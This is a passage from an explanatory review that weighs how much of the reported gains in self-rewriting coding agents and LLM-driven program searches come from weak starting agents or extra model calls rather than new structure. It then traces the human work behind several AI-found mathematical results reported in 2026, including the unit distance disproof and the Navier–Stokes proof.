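This result comes from one small model and one kind of question, and competition answers suit voting because they are easy to compare. The gains Hu and colleagues reported could still be real. They chose designs using 128 validation questions (or 32 questions asked five times), which is noisy, but they reported scores on separate test questions. Noise in the validation scores would have made the search pick the wrong design without inflating its final score. The larger problem is that the systems they compared made different numbers of model calls.

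### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a coding agent edits its own code, so there is no separate meta-agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version instead tests each change on coding tasks.

The system's base agent has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views or replaces whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept it simple so that improvement would be easy to see. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The child uses the same underlying language model as its parent and joins the archive if it can still edit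 code.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, about the same as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the apparent gain was therefore specific to those 50 tasks.

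The agent gave itself the ability to view selected lines of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These changes were useful, but the search largely added features the base agent lacked, and human engineers had already built similar ones into other coding agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of their system. In one, the base agent made every modification, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, so one bad change could hold back every later version. According to *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), 51.3 per cent of the agents that the full system generated for SWE-bench could still edit code, against 32.5 per cent in either reduced version. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a newer system, where keeping the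 initial agent as the permanent improver lowered the score by only 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. With recent models, the initial agent seems to be nearly as good at making improvements as its descendants.

Neither reduced version changes the starting agent, and most successors also use only one. An exception is *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which reran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Success rose from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided the search, but fell by 0.7 and 1.3 points on two other benchmarks. In the original experiment, by contrast, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored twice as high as the base agent on Polyglot.

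Lucky selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain on the 60 tasks. Ren and colleagues also built ELITE, which writes seven separate improvements, inspects their code and merges the compatible ones without running any benchmark task. It reached 85.6 per cent on the same tasks and gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on the other two benchmarks. In one ELITE run they examined closely, six of the first seven variants already scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent. Almost any competent edit to the starting agent recovered most of the gain from a search that used 810 task evaluations, which suggests that the starting agent was weak.

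ELITE was then given a stronger starting agent, the established open-source mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The gain on the 60 tasks was 11.7 points, less than half the earlier gain. The gains on the other two benchmarks were 8 and 6 points. Those scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests 50 tasks per benchmark, so the gains amount to four and three additional tasks in a single run. Because the model changed along with the agent, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting point, but it does show that ELITE can improve on an established human design.

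### Weak starts and extra attempts

The best evidence on weak starting points is in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, by Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026). They gave five frontier models deliberately plain scaffolds to improve, and also ran five existing human-made scaffolds on the same tasks. The final scores below are calculated from the normalised gains they report.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best human-made scaffold | Best optimised scaffold |
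|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 73% | 78% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 24% | 61% | 45% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 0% | 51% | 45% |

The GAIA scaffold was a stub that did nothing, so the models didn't need a working scaffold to start from. Their final scaffolds scored between 21 and 45 points higher than the starting ones. Compared with the best human-made scaffold, they scored 5 or 6 points higher on two benchmarks and lower on the other two. Even this comparison slightly favors the search, since the last column takes the best of 15 combinations of model and coding tool. Nobody had tuned the human-made scaffolds to these tasks. Ursekar and colleagues also found that the models improved weak scaffolds far more than strong ones.

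They also publish the history of one OfficeQA run by Claude Opus 5. Its last three edits did little more than raise the number of parallel attempts per question from three to four, then five, then six. The optimiser had arrived at a method similar to majority voting.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, checked how much of the usual gain comes from such extra attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they gave each method five tries per task. When the methods could check their answers against the tasks' own tests, the original scaffold solved 67.6 per cent of tasks in one try and 82.0 per cent in the best of five independent tries. An evolved scaffold solved 69.7 per cent in one try and 79.0 per cent in five. Evolution raised the one-try score by about 2 points, much less than the 14 points gained by running the original scaffold five times.

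Held-out tests don't remove this problem, because extra model calls help on new tasks too. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports that in ALFWorld, a simulated household, evolved scaffolds were nearly perfect even on types of task the researchers had withheld, because the stronger model that designed them had written its knowledge of the benchmark into the code. The answering model therefore started with help from another model's training data, which held-out tests also can't detect. Meta Agent Search paired a stronger designer with a weaker answerer too, but its math agents did well on other subjects, so benchmark knowledge probably doesn't explain all of its results.

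The clearest evidence that new structure helps comes from long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as it plays. Wang and colleagues started from well-engineered scaffolds and let the search adapt them to each game. At equal budgets, this beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80 per cent. Neither a weak start nor extra attempts can explain that result. But in the coding and question-answering experiments, most of the headline gain came from repairing a plain starting agent or making more model calls, and new structure usually added a few points.

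## What records of program searches show about new ideas

A final score doesn't show how a search reached it. Suppose a search on the circle puzzle lifts the total radius from 0.96 to 2.6. It may have switched to a numerical optimiser in its third edit and spent the rest of the run adjusting step sizes, or it may have tried a dozen layouts before one worked. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a search trace, a record of every program the system generated, with its parent, score and the prompt that led to it. With a trace, they can count the edits between the starting program and the winner, sort the edits by type and rerun parts of the search under different conditions.

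In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) published EvoTrace, a collection of 121 traces of program-search runs, and EvoReplay, a tool for rerunning parts of them. The traces cover four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical problems such as circle packing, and ten come from programming contests that give entries a graded score. Each run lasted 100 iterations.

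### What the edits did

The winning program was usually only a few edits away from the starting program, with a median of six edits on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. Most of the programs in a run were therefore not ancestors of the winner, though some may still have helped, because these systems also show the model other programs as inspiration. The model can also rewrite a whole program in one edit, so a few edits can make a large change.

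On the contest problems, the searches started with long programs and hardly changed their length. Many of these runs also achieved little. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of them on the contests' hidden tests, the winning program was better than the starting program in nine runs, worse in nine and no different in twelve.

A language model then sorted all the edits into nine types, often giving one edit several labels. The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers but not the algorithm. Architectural changes, which replace a core part of the algorithm with a different approach, were much rarer (1,075 of roughly 10,500 edits), but their odds of raising the score were 1.55 times as high as those of other edits. For example, if other edits succeeded 30 per cent of the time, architectural changes would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. Edits that brought in a new software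 library had an even higher odds ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and they were the only type on which the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's.

Efficiency improvements, tuning and the addition of new components next to old ones were more common among the winners' direct ancestors than among edits in general. Tuning was 1.27 times as common. An edit can raise the score simply because its parent was bad, so large gains from structural ideas don't show that those ideas produced most of the winners. In the paper's clearest example of a new library, the score rose by 0.991, but the parent still contained a placeholder comment where the original program should have been pasted in, so it probably barely worked.

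A structural edit also doesn't have to introduce a new family of methods. In one of the paper's examples, an edit replaces a 14-sided polygon of points with two nested seven-sided ones. This changes the design, but the program still places the points by a geometric rule.

In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines restored lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, another changed it back within five iterations, and later edits repeated the cycle. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical byte for byte, but the definition in their appendix also covers changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers, so the share of exact restorations is lower. The share of added lines counted as restored rose during 118 of the 121 runs, though some rise is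 expected because the stock of deleted lines can only grow.

Some of this churn comes from the edit format the systems use. On one contest problem, lines that differed from a deleted line only in their numbers made up 20 per cent of the changed code when the model wrote its edits as patches, but 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program each time.

The researchers also used the traces to check whether breakthroughs were due to luck. They took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their runs and sent the prompt that produced each one to a model ten more times. The replies almost never matched the original program, but the median reply reached 76 per cent of its score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the same prompt broadly reproduces the gain. This may overstate the result. If the parent program in the prompt already had 95 per cent of the new score, a reply that reaches 76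 per cent is worse than the parent.

### The tuning gap

If most edits change numbers, an ordinary tuning program might do the same job without a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues define a quantity that measures this. Write a program as p = s(θ), where the structure s is the code with its numerical settings left blank and θ is the list of values that fill the blanks. If f is the score, the best result that tuning can achieve with structure s is

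T(s) = max f(s(θ)), taken over all settings θ.

If the whole search reached a best score of E, the tuning gap is

Δ(s) = E − T(s).

Suppose a starting program scores 1.0, tuning its settings raises this to 1.8, and a search that can change any part of the program reaches 2.6. Tuning alone could have supplied 0.8 of the search's total gain of 1.6. The remaining 0.8, which required a change of structure, is the tuning gap. If tuning alone had reached 2.6, the gap would be zero and the search could have matched its score without new code. The gap can also be negative, meaning that tuning alone scores higher than the search, because a search doesn't always find the best settings for the programs it writes.

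To estimate T(s), EvoReplay has a language model pick up to eight numbers worth tuning, such as step sizes and tolerances, and propose a range for each. EvoReplay then tests 24 combinations. The first eight are random, and the other 16 come from Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings will do well. Because 24 tests can easily miss the best combination, the estimate of T(s) is likely too low, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The estimate also depends on which numbers the language model picks.

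Even so, the measured gaps were mostly zero or negative. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 tuned programs from the middle of mathematical runs with the final results of those runs, and 13 matched or beat them. The largest difference came from a problem about placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The search reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886, a gap of −0.365. The search had found a good structure but failed to find good settings for it.

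All these programs came from the middle of a run, and by then the search may have replaced everything in the original program. The result shows that on these problems, 24 tests of different settings could have taken the place of the later iterations. It doesn't show that the original program was good enough for anyone to have skipped the search and tuned it instead. Showing that would require calculating T(s) for the original program's structure.

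Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, made this comparison for the least-squares problem. In this problem, a computer has many more equations than unknowns and looks for the values that come closest to satisfying all of them. The aim was to reach a given accuracy as fast as possible. The starting program was already a modern expert method, which compresses the equations at random and uses the smaller system to speed up solving the full one. From this program, the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve for 200 proposals and, separately, two tuning methods for 200 trials each.

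ShinkaEvolve found a faster program than either tuning method did, though Pirazzini and Lange call such gains over well-designed tuning "modest yet significant". The tuning methods were unusually strong because the researchers had used their expertise to write a long list of options. Besides adjusting numbers, the methods could choose among five iterative solvers and several ways of compressing the equations. A tuner limited to the numbers in the starting program would presumably have done worse.

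The winning program stopped earlier than the original, used another known way of compressing the equations, compressed them further and ran more efficient code. Two of these four changes only altered settings. Tuning the winner afterwards made it another 1.11 times faster, so here too the search had missed some easy gains. The new structure did matter, but Pirazzini and Lange say that the programs they found often recombined techniques that experts already knew.

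### Repeated edits without selection

Selection might explain why searches change structure so rarely, since a system may drop a new design before improving it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested a model without selection. They gave it a short program, asked for a changed version, and repeated the request on each new version for 300 steps, keeping every valid program whatever it did.

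The programs are written in a small language with 17 commands and steer an agent around a grid. The researchers reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the structure and drops the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing" have the same skeleton because both contain one test and two alternative actions.

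They ran 150 chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, so over 93 per cent of the edits in those chains returned to a skeleton that the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons. Classical random mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143 from the same starting programs, so the programming language allowed many more skeletons than the model typically produced.

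The wording of the request greatly affected the number of skeletons. In 30 repeated chains, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons, about as many as random mutation, while a request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The low figure may show only that the model followed the instruction. By a count of the published list, 19 of the 50 wordings asked for slight, small, minor or similarly limited changes. The model also saw only the current program, without the earlier ones that real program-search systems put in the prompt, so it had no record of the structures it had already used. Some of those systems also reject new programs that are too similar to old ones.

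The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was also small. Gurkan and colleagues tried seven model configurations, with one chain for each of four wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to a single skeleton in at least one chain, while GPT-5 Mini visited up to 225 when it reasoned before answering. The experiment shows that, even without selection, a model can make hundreds of valid edits and hardly change the design. Because results varied so much between models, it doesn't show that language models in general run out of structures.

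### The starting program or the training data

A chain of edits could stay within the same few structures for at least two reasons. The model might stay close to whatever program is in its prompt, or its training might make it favour certain structures whatever program it is given. Different starting programs would lead to different results in the first case and similar results in the second, where changing the model would matter more.

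The choice of model had a large effect on how many structures a chain visited, while the size of the starting program had only a modest one. But these counts don't show whether the model or the starting program determined where a chain ended up. A chain that visits only one or two structures in 300 steps has probably stayed very close to its starting program, while one that visits ten may have moved to structures that the model tends to produce. To tell which influence was stronger, one would have to check whether chains from different starting programs end at the same structures.

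The model's preferences are also narrower than the limits of its training data. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited more structures with reasoning on than with it off, although its training data was presumably the same. It could evidently produce the other structures but rarely did so without reasoning.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the program in the prompt influences what the model writes. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, they estimated how much each part of a prompt contributed to the code that six open models wrote. The example program and the instruction on whether to refine it or invent something new contributed the most per word, and the example's score contributed the least. The loop still uses scores to select parents, but showing them to the model apparently has little effect on the next program it writes.

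Huang and colleagues then built a search that replaces the program in the prompt with one of five human-written algorithms at every tenth step. They measured how similar the programs in one run were to each other. The 41st program, which the model wrote from a newly inserted human algorithm, was very different from the first 40. The programs after it resembled the 41st more than the earlier ones, until another insertion shifted the search again.

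This influence can be useful. The search ranked best on average in five of six comparisons with other systems, which all started from a simple random search. When the researchers removed the best human algorithms from the set, performance dropped sharply. Part of the advantage may come from the human algorithms themselves, though, because the search starts with one of them as its best program so far and can return it unchanged.

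Pirazzini and Lange saw a case where the same effect was unhelpful. When they asked for 200 independent programs and gave the model the expert method and a detailed prompt, the best program was up to 1.48 times as fast as that method. When they gave it a basic textbook solver and a shorter prompt, it never improved on the solver. They changed the program and the prompt together, so either could be responsible.

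A search can also move away from its starting program and still depend on the training data, as the least-squares search probably did when it recombined known techniques. A more varied set of starting programs would reduce dependence on the starting program, but might not reduce dependence on the training data.

### Searches that keep improving

If new structures are rare, the most varied searches might do best. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* with 15 models on eight tasks. The models evolved programs that pack items into bins in two tasks, equations in two, prompts in two and routes between cities in two. On each task, every model worked in the same loop and from the same initial solutions, so differences in these could not explain why some models kept improving and others stalled.

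The researchers first measured how well each model solved the tasks directly, without a search. This skill explained about 10 per cent of the variation in final results. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 42.8 without a search, against 53.3 for GPT-4o, on a scale normalised to 100. After the search it was ahead, with 81.6 against 77.4. How often a search set a new best score explained about 20 per cent of the variation. Novelty, measured as the distance between a solution and the nearest earlier one, explained almost none.

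The 20 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because all the searches on a task began with the same best score. The final score is that starting score plus every improvement along the way, so a run with more improvements will tend to finish higher. The researchers ran a better test by pairing models that were about equally good at solving a task directly but differed in how often their edits improved on the parent solution. The final result got worse as the less reliable model wrote a larger share of the edits, at least for the routes and the packing programs. The effect was weaker on the prompt task. The researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes other things too, but the result fits the idea that a search depends on a steady supply of small improvements.

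Novelty made a new best score more likely only when the solutions in a generation were close together, and the benefit shrank as they spread out. The successful searches gradually concentrated on a promising area and tried new solutions within it, while the unsuccessful ones kept producing solutions that were very different from each other and rarely better.

The study mostly used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, and stronger models may be able to make larger changes that work the first time. Its measure of novelty is also a poor guide to new ideas. An unusual route between 60 cities scores as novel because it differs greatly from earlier routes, but it isn't a new method of finding routes. The study does show that a search can keep improving for a long time by refining its existing solutions. Choosing a model by its final scores in such a search will therefore tend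 to favor one that is good at refinement, which may not be the one most likely to find a new family of methods.

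## Mathematical proofs found by AI and the human work behind them

Program searches start from a working program, but the AI systems that settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026 apparently started from a problem statement, with no draft proof to improve. Everything else came from their training data, papers they could look up, or people who steered the run. These proofs are therefore good evidence about the role of human work other than an initial program or draft. Proofs also reveal more about their origins than scores do, because experts can read a proof and trace its ideas to earlier work.

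### Too many unit distances

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI (2026) announced that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

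Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, rescaled so that a distance that occurs often becomes 1. Before rescaling, the squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. Away from the edge, each grid point has 8 others at distance √5, because the steps (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1) have that length. It has 16 at distance √65 (65 = 5 × 13) and 32 at distance √1105 (1105 = 5 × 13 × 17). Multiplying by another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. But the products grow quickly and require larger grids, so the number of unit distances rises only slightly faster than the number of points.

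Number theorists write the grid points as a + bi and call them Gaussian integers. In this system 5 is no longer prime, since it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and such splittings produce the extra neighbours. In some larger systems, called number fields, a prime splits into many more factors. The size of a number field is called its degree. Erdős added primes within a fixed number system, while the model used a fixed set of primes and let the degree grow without limit. If f is half the degree, the construction gives at most A^f points and, up to a factor of 2, at least B^f unit distances, where A and B don't depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of unit distances among n points grows at least like n^(log B / log A), with an exponent above 1.

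Fields usually become more unwieldy as their degree rises, which would cancel the gain. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 provides an infinite tower of fields in which this doesn't happen. A counting step in the AI's proof resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna showed in 2021 how to make infinitely many primes split all the way up such a tower. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, examined the proof and published a simplified version. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, they trace the crucial ideas to these three groups and identify the growing degree as the new element.

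Sawin explains why people had missed it. Repeating Erdős's argument in a larger field gives the same bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he found that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Thomas Bloom adds that to succeed, a person would have had to know the relevant number theory and seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask.

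People contributed little during the run. OpenAI gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it generated this proof in one go. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Human readers checked and shortened the argument. Sawin, for example, noticed that a single prime was enough where the model had used many.

### Counting the hints

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. It uses the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The 2^k term is included because an expert without the hints could in principle try all 2^k possibilities.

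Gowers lists three hints for the unit distance proof. The first is to look for a counterexample, the second is to generalise the best known construction, and the third, which came from Sawin, is to use fields of growing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The first hint takes only one bit to state, but it was worth more than that because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. An expert might need more hints, but Gowers guesses that they would still be fairly short in total, and much shorter than those for Guth and Katz's human proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances.

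Nobody has calculated such a number, and Gowers calls these comparisons wild speculation. The idea is still useful because it takes the whole literature as the starting point and counts only what someone had to add. By this standard, the model added a small amount of information that was very hard to find. Gowers also predicted in May that AI would soon solve problems that people could not so readily dismiss as easier than expected.

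### A counterexample that fits on three lines

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, each given by a polynomial. If its Jacobian determinant, an expression built from its derivatives, is never zero, the map is reversible close to any given point. The Jacobian conjecture held that such a map is then reversible everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) states it in full. With p = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

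- p³z + y²p(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xp²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check this in a few minutes.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a degree-seven map like this one can have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to succeed.

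Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different roots splits into such a pair in three ways, so three inputs share an output. On a well-chosen slice of the space of all such pairs, multiplication becomes a map from ordinary three-dimensional space to itself. Tao can verify by calculation that the slice works but has no completely satisfying geometric reason why it does.

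It is hard to tell which human work the model used to find the Jacobian counterexample, because the formula doesn't show how it was found. The unit distance proof, by contrast, contains the tools it used. The geometric explanation of the counterexample relies on old mathematics, but people worked it out backwards from the formula, and the model may have taken another route. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This could describe either a single prompt or weeks of collaboration.

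### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by them can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Of the problem's four official versions, A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force. In September 2026 OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

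Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that uses an outside force. They combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade" that breaks down. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the combined force was rough and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this work and appears to have supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

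That announcement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), does give an unusually detailed account of the run:

1. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Separate groups received versions A and B and versions C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
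2. The researchers also assigned some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force at all.
3. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution into their prompts.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on to the others. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through.
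5. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write a version for the proof checker Lean and verify it.

Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers' role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The insights they carried came from the agents, so people mostly contributed management, but this included choosing research directions, such as which easier problem to try first and when to drop the rest. The machine-made Euler solution also served as a starting point, and nobody can say how much it mattered without a second run.

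The rumour that such problems could be solved was also useful information, much like the target size that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets. In this case it influenced the people, who then spent several million dollars on computing, according to an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI.

### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had been extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster published their results about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, including one showing that solutions to the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. In an accompanying statement, he said that OpenAI had started its effort after hearing of their progress, and asked whether its model had trained on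 the drafts they had put into Codex. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, and it recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. The pair had a verified Euler proof by 22 August, so if OpenAI is right, the model can't have learned that proof from their sessions. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no force.

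The proof is correct whoever is right, because Lean checked it. The dispute matters here because it is about which human work the run started from. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers were available to everyone and are the largest human contribution that outsiders have identified. Unpublished drafts would have been a second starting point, much closer to the answer. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether the drafts played any part.

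### A quantum theory in 1,147 pages

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that a theory with the required properties exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI announced such a proof in October 2026. Proving existence is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

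OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reports that they refused to publish its 1,147 pages before checking them, although mathematicians were asking to see the text. In the committee's statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report two shortcomings. First, the theorem OpenAI put into Lean was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Second, OpenAI's material does not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests.

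The second finding shows that the construction rests on human work, though it doesn't affect the proof's validity. The statement doesn't identify that work or estimate how much of the approach it already contained. It also doesn't describe the prompts, the number of agents or any guidance from people, so much less is known about what this proof started from than about what the Navier–Stokes proof started from.

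Missing citations are a problem in the unit distance case too. Wood points out that when a human author doesn't cite closely related work, readers assume the author didn't know it. A language model is in some sense "familiar" with all of that work, so a missing citation isn't evidence that the model had the idea independently, and readers lose the usual record of where the idea came from.

### An algorithm found without help

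The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Better methods take fewer, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Each extra variable would then multiply the time by a fixed factor on average. An algorithm that runs in 2^(o(n)) steps refutes the hypothesis, because its average factor approaches 1 as n grows. Anthropic and OpenAI each published such an algorithm in October 2026.

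Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "14M output tokens and no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, about 9,000 times as many.

"No human input" presumably means that nobody helped the model once it had the problem. The model could still have drawn on human work in its training data. The paper's 92 references include work on tensor rank, a measure of how complex a multi-dimensional array of numbers is, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In a 2024 paper it also cites, Björklund and Kaski proved that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about the limits of algorithms can't both be true, so people had already linked tensors to questions of this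 kind. Authors also cite papers for background, so the list doesn't show which ones the model needed.

Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis in the same month, and Anthropic says they did so independently. The two runs had the question and the published literature in common, which suggests that any sufficiently strong model that had read that literature could have found the refutation. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation than either model's followed a month later.

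The discovery is purely theoretical for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### What a proof checker evaluates

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle take a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language, and check whether each step follows from the rules. They are very strict, but they only accept or reject, so they don't provide a score that a search could use to measure its progress. They can approve individual steps of an unfinished proof, but they can't determine whether those steps will help complete it.

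OpenAI reports that it used Lean in the Navier–Stokes run only after the agents had found their proof. People checked the unit distance proof by reading it. The models seem to have relied largely on their own judgement about which approaches were promising. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, observed that the model's reasoning in the unit distance run moved quickly through a vast range of ideas, then became methodical once it reached the crucial one. That judgement came from training, so it is also partly a product of human work, although nobody can identify the papers it came from.

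A checker also can't verify that the formal theorem means what people take it to mean. Douglas and colleagues call this the hard question for a problem like Yang–Mills. If people formalise the wrong theorem, a correct proof of it will still pass, much as a faulty score let AlphaEvolve appear to beat the true minimum in the triangle problem.

The work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis raised a milder form of the problem. Szeider found that the theorem OpenAI verified in Lean gives a weaker bound than OpenAI's paper does, though one that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), says that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. A mismatch would be an error in the printed paper and would not affect the formal theorem. Someone still has to read that theorem and confirm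 that it contradicts the hypothesis. This kind of check is easy for the Jacobian counterexample, whose statement is short, but it took the Yang–Mills committee weeks.

### How far the proofs went beyond earlier work

All five results go beyond the work they started from, in the weakest sense. Proofs aren't scored, but each of these settled a question that the best earlier work had left open.

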